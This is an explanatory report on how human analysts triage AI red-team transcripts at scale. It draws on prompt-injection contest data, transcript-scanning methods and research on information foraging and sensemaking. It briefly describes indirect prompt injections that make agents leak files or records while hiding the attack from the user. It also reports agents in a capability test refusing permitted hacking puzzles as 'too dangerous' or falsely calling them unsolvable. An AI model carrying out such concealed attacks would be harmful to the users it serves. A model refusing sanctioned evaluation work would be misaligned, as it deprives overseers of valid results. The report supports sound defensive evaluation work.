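# How Human Analysts Make Sense of Red-Team Findings at Scale

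## What is in a red-team record, and how is it reviewed?

Red-teaming an AI system means probing it as an adversary would, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. The method began in military war-gaming and came to AI through computer security. A red-teamer may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. Some red-teamers test AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. A red-teamer may try to make an agent forward private files to a stranger by planting a command in an email the agent will read. Security researchers call the planted command an indirect prompt injection.

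Every attempt leaves a transcript, a full record of the prompts, replies, tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote out. It comes with timestamps, error codes and often a score. An exercise can produce thousands of transcripts, or more than a million. Its sponsors need a short list of findings, which are problems that a reviewer has confirmed, described and judged worth reporting. No team can read everything, so every review involves triage, which means deciding which items a person will examine, in what order, and which to close unread.

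*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares written instructions under which human red-teamers mostly write prompts, and some also check the replies for violations. A model or classifier, called a judge, often makes the first decision about whether an attack succeeded. Staff from the developer, a government institute or a contractor then read some of the material. Their conclusions affect which weaknesses the developer fixes or trains against, whether an evaluator trusts a test result, and what a compliance officer will sign.

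Signal is the evidence in the transcripts that affects what reviewers should conclude about the system. Reviewers can lose it while finding and choosing material to read (foraging), extracting evidence and arranging it in categories, timelines or tables (schematizing), or weighing rival explanations against that evidence (hypothesis testing).

### How much there is to read

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Contestants attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk and the contestant had to get another patient's records out of it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, nearly fifty times the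 number of entries in the red-team dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, which is an attack success rate (the share of attempts that a judge scores as successful) of 3.4%. The paper's figure is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt. Reading all 1.8 million attempts at one minute each would take one person 30,000 hours, or about seventeen working years.

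Automated systems judged submissions first, and the institute's experts reviewed appeals that needed a closer look. Appeals mainly catch successes that the judge missed, because contestants competing for prize money have no reason to report one that it accepted by mistake. To build a benchmark (a fixed test set) from the contest, the team filtered the successes with a stricter automated judge, then sampled up to five for each pairing of model and target behaviour. That left 4,700 attacks, about one for every 380 attempts.

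*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest in which most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 contestants held 271,588 chats with 13 models. They could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 chats, of which 8,648 passed. The success rate was 3.2% of all chats, or 12.8% of submissions, and about 204,000 chats were never judged. The contestants therefore did the first triage, and they were looking for successful attacks. If an agent did something strange that didn't help the contestant, the transcript is probably among the three quarters that were not submitted.

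In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The language model did not have access to the planted text or the agent's reasoning.

Dziemian and colleagues again started with automated analysis to identify the strategies contestants had used. One model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, producing over 150,000 descriptions. An algorithm grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters by similarity, a model summarised ten descriptions from each cluster, and a stronger model cut the summaries to a short list. People then inspected the list and settled on 27 strategies. The summaries covered at most 10,000 descriptions, so more than nine tenths of the descriptions affected the outcome only through the clustering. A rare strategy in a large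 cluster was therefore unlikely to reach a human reader.

A large collection of attacks can also be less varied than its size suggests. The team removed exact duplicates but kept near-copies because it saw no clearly right way to remove them. One contestant used a single template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, raises the same concern about red-team collections in general. The supply of attacks also keeps growing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the injection contest in April, June, July and August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports an October relaunch aimed at agents, with $300,000 in prizes.

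### Base rate, precision and recall

A person or a tool flags a transcript that may contain a problem. The usefulness of a set of flags depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain a real problem. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain one. Recall is the share of transcripts with a real problem that are flagged, and reviewers who read only flagged transcripts miss the rest.

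If 30 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real problem, the base rate is 3%, close to the success rate per attempt in the two contests. A tool might flag 24 of those 30 transcripts and 48 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| No problem | 48 | 922 | 970 |
| Total | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

Precision here is 24 out of 72, or 33%, so two thirds of the transcripts the reviewer opens are false alarms. Recall is 24 out of 30, or 80%, so the tool misses six problems. A random spot check of fifty of the 928 unflagged transcripts would find none of those six about seven times in ten. Overall accuracy obscures both kinds of error. The tool is right about 946 transcripts in 1,000, but a tool that flagged nothing would be right about 970.

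Precision also drops when problems become rarer, even if the tool stays the same. With five real problems instead of 30, this tool would catch four and raise about 49 false alarms, for a precision near 8%. As the system under test improves, reviewers therefore spend a larger share of their time on false alarms.

### Seven steps, worked through on one case

The field has no standard way of reading transcripts in bulk. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026), written by a group mostly from UK AISI, proposes one. It organizes common practice into a sequence of steps and illustrates them with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the same sequence in plain language and reports that the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. Inspect Scout runs scanners,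 a term for any automated method that searches transcripts for a pattern, from keyword matching to a language model.

Their example comes from a capability test, not from red-teaming. Agents attempted Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. The first step is to define the purpose, which here was to check whether the scores were valid before interpreting them. To judge that, the team needed the context of the runs, including the agents' tools, limits and prompt.

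The team then built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models, after dropping empty and incomplete runs and standardising the metadata. This filtering is sensible, but it may remove runs worth reading in a red-team exercise, such as one that broke off halfway.

The third step is to look at the material by hand, which Dubois and colleagues note people are often tempted to rush or skip. After scores on the puzzles came out unexpectedly low, the team searched the messages for keywords and read low-scoring samples. They found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped partway. To see how common this was, they wrote a scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases. Further reading showed that the scanner was inadequate because models phrased refusals in many ways, which varied between model generations, and some plain refusals contained no obvious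 keyword. The paper doesn't report how many refusals the scanner missed, so its recall is unknown.

The better scanner depended on that reading, so the choice of what to read matters. Dubois and colleagues recommend supplementing a random sample with transcripts of different lengths, scores close to the pass mark, runs that hit a limit, and successes after suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. Reviewers should also over-sample rare but important categories. For example, if mental health crises matter a great deal but make up only 5% of conversations, they should make up more than 5% of the sample.

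In the fourth step, the analyst narrows the broad question to one with observable signs. For example, "Can I trust this evaluation?" became whether refusals were causing failures. Refusals could show up directly, such as in an explicit "I cannot", or indirectly, such as in drifting to another topic.

In the fifth step, the team built a scanner from a language model. It read each transcript whole, because a model can refuse at first and comply later, and chose among four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, the last for an agent that never attempts the task. They tried the scanner on ten transcripts, then on twenty, and rewrote the prompt after noticing that it sometimes continued the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript. They also advise making a scanner cite the part of the transcript it relies on, because scanners sometimes report content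 that is not there. *Transect* (2026), a newer system built on Inspect Scout, extends this approach for very long runs and produces a report that links each scanner output to its source turns.

The sixth step, validation, compares the scanner's labels with human ones. The scanner scored 99.0% accuracy across the four labels and an F1 of 0.998 on whether a refusal occurred. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A perfect tool scores 1, and the tool in the table above would score 0.47. The scanner's results are excellent, but the report of them is inconsistent. Dubois and colleagues say they validated GPT-5, then attribute the scores to Sonnet 4. They also give the size of the validation set as both 400 samples and a quarter of the data, which would be about 312. A single researcher supplied the human labels, which they justify on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. For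 subjective qualities such as harmfulness, which are mostly what red-team reviewers have to label, they recommend several raters, ideally blind to the scanner's output.

Checking the labels also revealed a gap in the categories. Some models abandoned the puzzle and declared it unsolvable, or blamed the computing environment. The team widened "indirect refusal" to include these cases and ran the scanner again on the same validation set, so the new definition was tested on examples that had helped shape it. The definition counts an agent that calls a puzzle unsolvable as refusing, though whether it is refusing or merely mistaken is a matter of interpretation.

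When a scanner reports only its hits, reviewers should also sample the transcripts it didn't flag to look for missed signal. Without that sample, they can calculate the scanner's precision but can't estimate its recall.

The last step is to use the results. Some need immediate action, such as rerunning a task that the model refused. Others are used for statistics, for instance to test whether certain tasks provoke more refusals.

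### Human review inside an automated system

Commercial products now run much of this sequence without a person. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe one that their own company, Dreadnode, built, so this is a vendor's account. An operator types a goal in ordinary language. An agent selects and runs the attacks, and a judge model scores how fully the target complied, from 0 to 1. That score and the type of harm determine a severity, from "info" to "critical". Dreadnode calls each result a finding, but no person has confirmed it yet, so it is closer to a flag.

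After all this, the human operator can open any finding, read the most successful prompt and the reply, and follow a link to the whole conversation. The operator can then change the label (jailbreak, partial, refusal or error), adjust the severity and record a reason, and the dashboard recalculates its totals. Dheekonda and colleagues justify human review by pointing to the judges' known faults. For example, a judge may score a reply as a full jailbreak (complete compliance with the harmful request) when the model complied only in part and surrounded its answer with warnings.

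Their demonstration on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, shows how little time an operator may have to review each finding. In about three hours, the system made 674 attacks comprising 7,727 trials and issued 573 findings. An operator who read every finding in that time would have had about 19 seconds for each. The paper does not report how many findings anyone opened or relabelled.

An executive who saw only the headline success rate of 85% would greatly overestimate how often the model gave way. That rate matches 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) were classed as jailbreaks and 20 as partial, while the model refused the other 253. If each attack yields at most one finding, then 152 findings come from attacks that the model refused, which is also the number of findings rated "low" severity.

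This kind of review can remove false alarms. It improves recall less, because 101 of the attacks produced no finding and an operator working down the list of findings has no reason to open those attacks.

### What practitioners report

How people do this work day to day is harder to establish. The closest evidence is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, February 2026), an interview study of 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science. The researchers found them through public datasets and papers, and excluded projects on security exploits and code generation. The study covers academic dataset builders far better than staff reviewers at a large AI company, and it relies on participants' own accounts of their work.

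Most interviewees trusted human judgement more than automated verdicts, but only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation or inspection in their own work. The usual obstacle was the volume of material. One interviewee, who had run competitions with more than two million interactions, said "it is quite infeasible for us to even hire people" to read them. Those who did use annotators recruited them from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, or from among students and colleagues, and most had no specific criterion for choosing them. Review methods also varied. One interviewee read samples to get a feeling for how the model behaved and changed the algorithm accordingly. Another checked the material first by machine, then with a set of rules, "and finally using human eyes".

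Even human reviewers often found the labels hard to assign. A reply may open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. A model may answer a question about bomb-making with fictional instructions that would not work, and annotators have to decide whether engaging with the question is itself a failure. Some attacks succeed only once. One interviewee working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Some of these cases call for a chemist or a lawyer, but none of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

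Their automated judges had often received little checking either. One interviewee warned that researchers adopt a language model as judge without first testing it on the task at hand. Such testing is the sixth step in the sequence Dubois and colleagues set out. Another interviewee complained that the same judge could give the same prompt different scores.

Few studies have directly observed people reviewing red-team transcripts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because outsiders can seldom observe red-teaming. Companies often do it in proprietary or confidential settings, and academic groups typically keep their projects confidential until they publish. Much of the evidence on how reviewers search, sort and reason therefore has to come from security operations and intelligence analysis, where researchers have studied analysts directly.

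## What do foraging and sensemaking research predict about reviewers?

In the 1990s Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, borrowed a theory from ecology to explain how people search through more documents than they can read. Ecologists had used the theory to predict how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on. *Information foraging* (1999) assumes that, when they can, people change their strategy or rearrange their material to gain valuable information at the highest possible rate. Related research on sensemaking covers how people turn what they have found into an explanation.

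Foraging and sensemaking research covers document search, web browsing, the design of a training course and intelligence analysis, so any prediction about red-team reviewers is an extrapolation. The research applies most closely when reviewers work from clusters, scores and summaries, because some of the early studies used a similar setup.

### Clusters, scent and diet

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) analysed Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing a collection of more than a million news articles, abstracts and official notices. The program sorted documents into about ten clusters by the similarity of their text, then showed the user typical words from each cluster and the titles of its three most typical documents. The user chose promising clusters, and the program divided them again. In foraging theory, each cluster is a patch, a place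 where related items lie close together, and moving between patches takes time.

People choose where to look by information scent, meaning cues such as a link's label or the snippet under a search result. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes a study that recorded four people browsing the web on two tasks. People looking for a set of film posters, where few cues may have pointed to the target, backtracked more than people looking up a theatre troupe's performance. A computer model scored each link by how closely its words related to the user's goal, and those scores strongly predicted which links people followed and when they gave up on a site. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) compared a related model with the behaviour of people using Scatter/Gather.

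For a reviewer, the scent of a transcript is its judge score, its cluster label, a one-line summary and perhaps its first few turns. Cluster labels describe typical members. If an agent does something new and dangerous in one transcript in a cluster of 300, and the rest are ordinary refusals, the label gives a reviewer no reason to open that transcript. The cluster summaries in the injection contest had this weakness.

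Foragers also decide which kinds of item to take, which ecologists call choosing a diet. Bryant retells Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a business by email. Any message takes her a minute to read. An order earns her $10, and one junk message in a hundred saves her $10, so reading junk is worth an average of ten cents per minute. If she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, orders alone bring in about four cents per minute, so she should read the junk too. If she gets one order an hour, orders bring in about 16 cents per minute, so she should delete the junk unread. The amount of junk doesn't affect either decision.

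By the same rule, a reviewer of the 1,000 transcripts in the earlier table should ignore everything the tool did not flag. Flagged transcripts are about fifty times likelier to contain a real problem, so if all transcripts take equally long to read, reading the flagged ones turns up problems about fifty times faster. The reviewer should still ignore the unflagged transcripts even if there were a hundred times as many, containing 600 problems instead of six, as long as new flagged ones kept arriving.

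A rational reader becomes more selective as the supply of material grows. In *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) considered an analyst who starts receiving more periodicals of every quality. The analyst's best response is to skip more of the poor ones. If a red team generates ten times as many attacks, its reviewers may therefore open a narrower range of transcripts than before.

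These predictions depend on how one measures value. If every finding counts equally, a reviewer does best by collecting near-copies of a known attack. If only new kinds of failure count, most of those copies are worth nothing, and an unflagged transcript may be worth a great deal. Bryant considers measuring value the hard part of applying the theory to intelligence work, where analysts often learn what they need to know only as they go.

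### When to leave a cluster

Foraging theory measures success by the rate of gain:

R = G / (time between patches + time within patches)

G is the total value gained. Suppose that all clusters are alike, that switching to a new one takes b minutes, and that a reviewer who has spent t minutes in a cluster has made g(t) findings there. The rate is then

R(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

It peaks where its derivative is zero, which happens when g′(t) × (b + t) = g(t). Dividing both sides by (b + t) gives

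g′(t) = g(t) / (b + t) = R

A reviewer who wants the most findings per hour should move on when the marginal gain, the rate at which findings are still coming in, has fallen to the average rate over the whole job. That average includes time lost to switching. Ecologists call this result Charnov's marginal value theorem.

For example, a reviewer might find 10(1 − e^(−t/20)) of the ten findings in a cluster after t minutes. The reviewer starts by finding one every two minutes and slows down as the obvious ones run out. For this curve, the leaving rule becomes e^(t/20) = 1 + t/20 + b/20, which a spreadsheet can solve by trial and error.

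| | Switching takes 10 minutes | Switching takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to stay | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Findings made per cluster | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Findings left unread | 42% | 66% |
| Findings per hour | 12.7 | 19.8 |

A team that speeds up its review software could therefore report 56% more findings per hour while its reviewers leave two thirds of each cluster's findings unread. A reviewer would have to spend 46 minutes on a cluster to make 90% of its findings. If switching clusters takes ten minutes, staying that long would lower the rate by a quarter, from a maximum of 12.7 findings per hour to 9.6, but raise recall from 58% to 90%.

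Quick switching is harmful only if reviewers stop after one pass. The theorem assumes that there is always another patch, but a red-team exercise has a fixed number of transcripts. Suppose there are 20 such clusters, with 200 findings in all. Reviewers who follow the rule with the slow software finish one pass in about nine hours and make 115 findings. With the fast software, they finish in under three and a half hours and make 68. If they kept using the fast software for the full nine hours and divided the time evenly among the clusters, they would make 143. Stopping after one pass is tempting when a manager tracks findings per hour.

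The order of transcripts within a cluster also affects how long a reviewer should spend on it. In Scatter/Gather, relevant and irrelevant titles appeared in random order, so users found relevant ones at a steady rate. If all clusters are alike, a user should then read each one to the end, because the overall average includes switching time and so stays below that rate. Pirolli and Card showed that sorting the titles by likely relevance would make relevant titles less frequent as the user read on, raise the overall rate of finding them, and shorten the optimal time in each cluster. Sorting a cluster of transcripts by judge score should have the same effects, but the unread transcripts would then contain the successful attacks that the judge scored too low.

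The experiments that Bryant reviews suggest that people get fairly close to the best time to leave a task without calculating it. When people could switch between two tasks, their behaviour best fitted a rule in which patience falls steadily and rises a little with each success. A reviewer using this rule will stay in a cluster with frequent small findings, but will give up on a cluster before reaching its only serious failure in the fortieth transcript.

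Skim readers do something similar within a text, reading a section until the rate of useful information drops below some threshold and then skipping to the next. This strategy relies on the start of a section to indicate how useful the rest is, so it works badly when useful passages are scattered at random. A long agent run is a poor candidate for skimming because forty harmless steps may come before the one that leaks a file.

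### The cost of changing categories

Finding transcripts is only part of a reviewer's work. Russell and colleagues, a Xerox team that included Pirolli and Card, warned that faster retrieval alone may help very little, even in jobs that involve a lot of retrieval. Their main case was a group designing a general training course on laser printers for Xerox technicians. The course had to cover 21 printers, each documented in 10 to 20 manuals of 30 to 300 pages.

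The designers first needed a representation, a standard form with fields for a printer's parts, functions and faults. They went through four versions of it. The first had no fields for components or failure modes, so people would have recorded those details inconsistently or not at all. The third didn't clearly distinguish subsystems from components, so two people could reasonably have described the same printer quite differently. Designing and trying out the forms took two months. Three groups then spent five months filling them in, at about 190 pages per group per day.

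Russell and colleagues saw the same cycle in all their other cases, including a business analyst's newsletter and an algebra course. People look for a representation, put data into it and come across residue, their term for data that does not fit and fields nobody uses. Residue prompts them to split, merge or add categories, and the cycle starts again. The total effort goes into finding a representation, finding the data, entering it and doing the final task. In the printer project, extracting and entering data took more than 75% of the time. That work later let a program group the printers' features automatically, and the designers could try about ten times as many topic sequences as in earlier courses.

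Red-team reviewers face the same demands on their time when they sort failures into types. Someone who has labelled 400 transcripts at three minutes each has spent 20 hours, and adding a category may mean going back over all of them. The more they have labelled, the more tempted they will be to put an odd case under "other" or into the nearest existing type. This prediction follows from Russell and colleagues' analysis of the effort involved in sensemaking, but they did not test it. A ready-made list of attack types saves the time needed to design one, but it is likely to leave residue (cases that don't fit the list) if the system fails in ways the list's designers had not seen.

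Language models have changed how much work some of these steps take. A team that widens a category can now rerun a scanner instead of rereading every transcript, although redoing the human labels used to check the scanner still takes time. Deadlines matter as well, because careful structure takes a lot of work at the start. Russell and colleagues describe a crossover point before which an informal manual method gives better results than a structured one. For a review due on Friday, notes and a rough list may work better than a database, even if a month's work would justify one.

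### Pirolli and Card's two loops

In 2005 Pirolli and Card combined these ideas into a model of how intelligence analysts work. They drew on cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for getting experts to reveal the thinking behind their work, and on recordings of people thinking aloud. Rojo's summary, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, describes the paper as a preliminary attempt to generalise about a field with few experimental studies.

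The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for material, filter it, read it and extract evidence. In the sensemaking loop, they develop an explanation that fits the evidence. The material shrinks and becomes more structured as it moves through six stages. The last two columns of this table apply the stages to transcript review.

| Stage | How analysts reach it | Counterpart in transcript review | How a reviewer could lose signal |
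|---|---|---|---|
| External data sources | Collection | All transcripts, scores and logs | Someone deletes runs that broke off halfway |
| Shoebox | Search and filter | Transcripts set aside for reading | The scanner uses the wrong keywords |
| Evidence file | Read and extract | Saved quotations and tool calls | The reader skims past a late step |
| Schema | Schematize | A table of failure types or a timeline of one run | Two different causes get the same label |
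| Hypotheses | Build a case | Possible explanations of a failure | The reviewer considers only one |
| Presentation | Tell the story | The list of findings | A rare, severe failure disappears into an average |

Pirolli and Card count reading and extraction as foraging. For transcripts, extraction fits better with schematizing, because a reviewer who copies out a passage has already decided what it is evidence of.

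Analysts also move down through the stages. Suppose a reviewer has concluded that an email agent forwards private files when a planted message claims to come from the IT department. A colleague asks whether claiming to be from IT makes a difference. The reviewer checks the table of failures, but it has no column for the supposed sender. Only some of the saved quotations include that detail, so the reviewer reopens the transcripts in the shoebox. Those all show successful attacks. To find out how often the same trick failed, the reviewer has to search the full collection for messages claiming to be from IT that the agent ignored.

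A reviewer who skips that last search may report the wrong cause. If the agent resisted nine out of ten messages supposedly from IT and also nine out of ten from strangers, the supposed sender had no effect. If the model is right, analysts are likely to skip follow-up searches that are slow. Making those searches faster is one of the model's leverage points, the places where better tools should help most.

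The other leverage points in the foraging loop also concern time and attention. Analysts divide their effort between exploring (looking widely), enriching (narrowing the material to a more relevant set) and exploiting (reading it closely). A tool can ease that trade-off by combining a quick, rough look at everything with careful reading of a small part. Highlighted names and automatic summaries reduce scanning time. Analysts also lose time when a new task or an anomaly pulls them away from their work, and tools could reduce that loss.

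Mental limits constrain the sensemaking loop. People can keep only a few hypotheses and pieces of evidence in mind at once, so a visual display can serve as extra memory. They tend to interpret data to match what they expect, which tools might counter by helping them generate more explanations. Because people also tend to ignore evidence against a favoured explanation, Pirolli and Card wanted analysts to focus more on evidence that distinguishes between explanations.

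Designers of analysis software widely adopted the model, but it poorly matches the findings of a study that followed people through whole projects. In *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, Kang and Stasko (2014) observed 14 students in three teams in an intelligence programme at Mercyhurst College. Each team spent ten weeks on a client's question, such as what distinguishes employees who pose a threat to a defence department. Information collection ran from the start until the ninth week and overlapped with analysis, and the observers often couldn't tell which phase a team was in.

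Kang and Stasko concluded that deciding what to ask, what to collect and which criteria to use mattered more than analysing the collected data. One team was still revising its map of the problem in week seven. Two other teams built spreadsheets and used the empty cells to decide what to look for next. In transcript review, reviewers would likewise decide what to look for from the columns their team set up in its first days, and they would tend not to record anything that has no column.

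The participants were trainees, and the researchers themselves acted as the client for one team. The observers attended only about three hours of team meetings and otherwise relied on interviews, documents and the teams' shared web pages. The study is good evidence that the stages overlap in practice. It doesn't show that stages are useless for locating errors, because a reviewer can move back and forth between them and still lose a particular failure at one identifiable point.

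### The data-frame model

Data-frame theory, the main rival to Pirolli and Card's model, has no stages. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, introduced it in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, according to Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*. Klein's company had developed it in earlier work for the US Army. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* calls it the most influential theory of sensemaking among researchers who study decisions in real working conditions.

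A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story, a map or a script, that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. In *FOCUS*, the fullest early account, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) argue that the first one or two important pieces of data act as anchors that suggest a frame. The frame then affects what a person notices, treats as noise or looks for. On this view, the evidence a person interprets is not neutral, because the frame has already helped to select it.

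The model has six activities, which can occur in almost any order. For example, a reviewer might read a run in which an agent calls a hacking puzzle unsolvable and stops, and adopt the frame that the agent refused. The reviewer elaborates this frame by finding similar remarks in other runs. An error message about a missing tool gives the reviewer a reason to question it. The reviewer may preserve the frame by deciding that the agent used the error as an excuse, or compare it with the idea that the test environment was broken. If neither explanation fits, the reviewer has to seek a new frame. Changing to one is called reframing.

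Preserving a frame is often right, since much surprising data is wrong. It becomes dangerous when someone explains away one discrepancy after another. Sieck and colleagues developed this part of the model using 14 accounts by researchers at Klein's company of their own experiences getting lost while driving. Lost drivers "bend the map" by finding reasons why an unexpected street is consistent with where they think they are.

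### Where each model expects errors

In both models, expectations distort judgement, but the models differ on when the distortion starts and what would prevent it. In Pirolli and Card's 2005 model, reviewers miss failures largely because searching takes effort and attention is limited, and bias enters when they explain what they have gathered. Better search should therefore raise recall, and a prompt to consider other explanations should help near the end of the review. In the data-frame model, a mistaken frame affects the search itself, so a late prompt comes after the reviewer has passed over much of the evidence for other explanations. The reviewer may also read the decisive transcript and dismiss it as noise.

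Sieck and colleagues found some evidence of that last kind of loss. They gave 12 US Army specialists in information operations, six experts and six novices, a series of situation reports based on real events in Bosnia. In one scenario, sewage problems at a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which spread when people moved to another camp. The participants read the reports one at a time, so they didn't have to search for information. Even so, novices were more likely than experts to treat important signals as noise, and they tended to take data at face value where experts questioned its quality.

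Experts and novices reasoned in much the same way, and both looked for links everywhere, even to reports the researchers had included as distractions. The experts made more connections because they knew more about how such situations work. The researchers concluded that teaching novices to think like experts would achieve little. If that holds for red-teaming, a reviewer without chemistry training will gain more from working beside a chemist than from a course in analytic method.

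The formal tests of the model are weak. When Sieck and colleagues recoded data from 11 of the specialists, experts seemed more inclined to understand the situation before proposing action, devoted a larger share of their comments to decisions and used fewer words such as "maybe". None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.101, 0.063 and 0.085). Experts did not question their frames more than novices did. Both groups mostly elaborated the frame they had, and comparisons between frames made up 5% or less of their sensemaking comments. A later round had 60 participants, but their peers had named only four of them as experts. The researchers' conclusion that experts asked better questions about anomalous evidence is plausible but based on very few experts.

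In *The Question of Questioning*, Lehman (2024) studied the step the model most depends on, questioning the frame. Across seven studies, she examined whether people do this unprompted and tested three strategies that encourage it by having them imagine how the situation could have been different. One study applied a strategy to academic hiring, which resembles triage in that a panel has to judge many files on limited evidence.

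Foraging theory has the better experimental record, because it makes numerical predictions that researchers can check against clicks and reading times. These checks come mostly from web browsing and laboratory tasks, often with very few people. Pirolli and Card took the times in their Scatter/Gather analysis from four users, including themselves. They also cautioned that an optimal strategy describes what would be advantageous, and that people may not achieve it. The 2005 model of the two loops makes fewer precise predictions, and Kang and Stasko's observations are evidence against reading it as a sequence of steps.

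A red team could compare the two explanations by mixing failures its reviewers missed with harmless runs and giving the transcripts, without scores or cluster labels, to reviewers who had not seen them. If these reviewers recognise the failures, the original reviewers probably missed them during search. If they read the transcripts and pass them as harmless, better search would not have helped. The team could also give two groups the same transcripts in different orders. The data-frame model predicts that the first few transcripts will influence how each group interprets the rest, and a queue that always starts with the judge's highest scores gives every reviewer the same anchors.

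## What do analysts miss while searching and selecting?

We can tell what a searcher missed only if someone else knows what the collection contained. Few researchers have checked this with working professionals. One group studied intelligence analysts and another studied lawyers, and in both cases the searchers missed most of the best material without realising it.

### Eight searches for the cause of a rocket failure

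In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) gave ten professional intelligence analysts a database of about 2,000 press and trade reports. They asked each analyst for a short spoken briefing on why Europe's Ariane 501 rocket failed in June 1996 and what the failure led to. The rocket had exploded about half a minute into its first flight. Its software came from the slower Ariane 4 and could not store the new rocket's larger value for horizontal velocity.

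The analysts had 7 to 30 years of experience, but none had been following this rocket programme. They had three to four hours and tools much like those they used at work: keyword search, lists of titles and dates, and a text editor. They thought aloud while two researchers watched.

The task imitated a common demand on analysts. One analyst described being given 24 hours to report everything known about a country's command structure. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated he could scan 15,000 in a day.

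About 60% of the Ariane reports dealt with the causes or effects of the accident, another 35% gave useful context, and 5% were irrelevant. The researchers rated only nine reports, less than half a percent of the database, as "high-profit", meaning on topic and especially informative.

The analysis excludes two sessions. In one, the analyst investigated the wrong satellite failure. In the other, the analyst would not finish without a printer, because he worked by laying printed reports side by side and marking discrepancies.

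The remaining eight analysts searched in much the same way. Participant 5 first searched for the European Space Agency's name and initials, which returned 725 reports. He cut these to 419 by excluding everything before June 1996, and ran no more keyword searches. He opened 28 reports from the list of titles and dates, and based his briefing mainly on three. Across the group, the final query returned between 22 and 419 reports, and each analyst opened between 4 and 29 of them and relied heavily on one to four.

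We can calculate from the published figures how many high-profit reports the analysts missed at each step. Eight analysts could each have opened nine of these reports, for a total of 72 chances. Their final queries returned 43, and they opened 14, so they missed 29 at the query and another 29 when choosing from the list of titles. (Participant 5 opened two high-profit reports according to the paper's tables but six according to its text, which would reduce the second number to 25.) A red team could do the same calculation for a failure it discovers late if its software had logged what each filter returned and what each reviewer opened.

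Some analysts missed high-profit reports while searching, and others while choosing which reports to open. Two analysts ran narrow queries that returned 22 and 29 reports, only one of which was high-profit. Another analyst had seven of the nine high-profit reports in their results but opened only two of them, and a fourth had eight but opened none. Better search terms would have helped the first two analysts but not the other two.

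The titles were a poor guide. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little in it, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software" was one of the nine. A reviewer choosing among one-line summaries of transcripts has the same problem.

Some analysts said they should run new searches, or that they didn't know what was in the database, but they didn't act on it. Each new query erased the record of which reports they had opened and undid their window arrangement, and under the patch-leaving rule, the effort of switching is a reason to stay with the current search. One analyst stopped after opening seven of 184 reports because, judging by the remaining titles, "it looks like I won't come up with anything new". His briefing contained more mistakes than anyone else's.

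### Did persistence make the difference?

Patterson and colleagues grouped the eight analysts by whether they relied on at least one high-profit report, then scored each briefing on 20 topics.

| Average per analyst | Relied on a high-profit report (4 people) | Did not (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Reports read | 22 | 7 |
| High-profit reports opened | 3 | 0.5 |
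| Accurate statements | 9 | 7.5 |
| Inaccurate statements | 0 | 1.5 |

The paper reports an average of 11 accurate statements for the first group, but the individual scores it lists average 9. The first group therefore led the second by 1.5 accurate statements, not 3.5.

The researchers' explanation is that the first group persisted for longer and read more. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), the longer technical report on the same sessions, compares the groups on nine other possible causes, including search tactics and prior knowledge. None had much support. For instance, both groups averaged about 11 years of experience.

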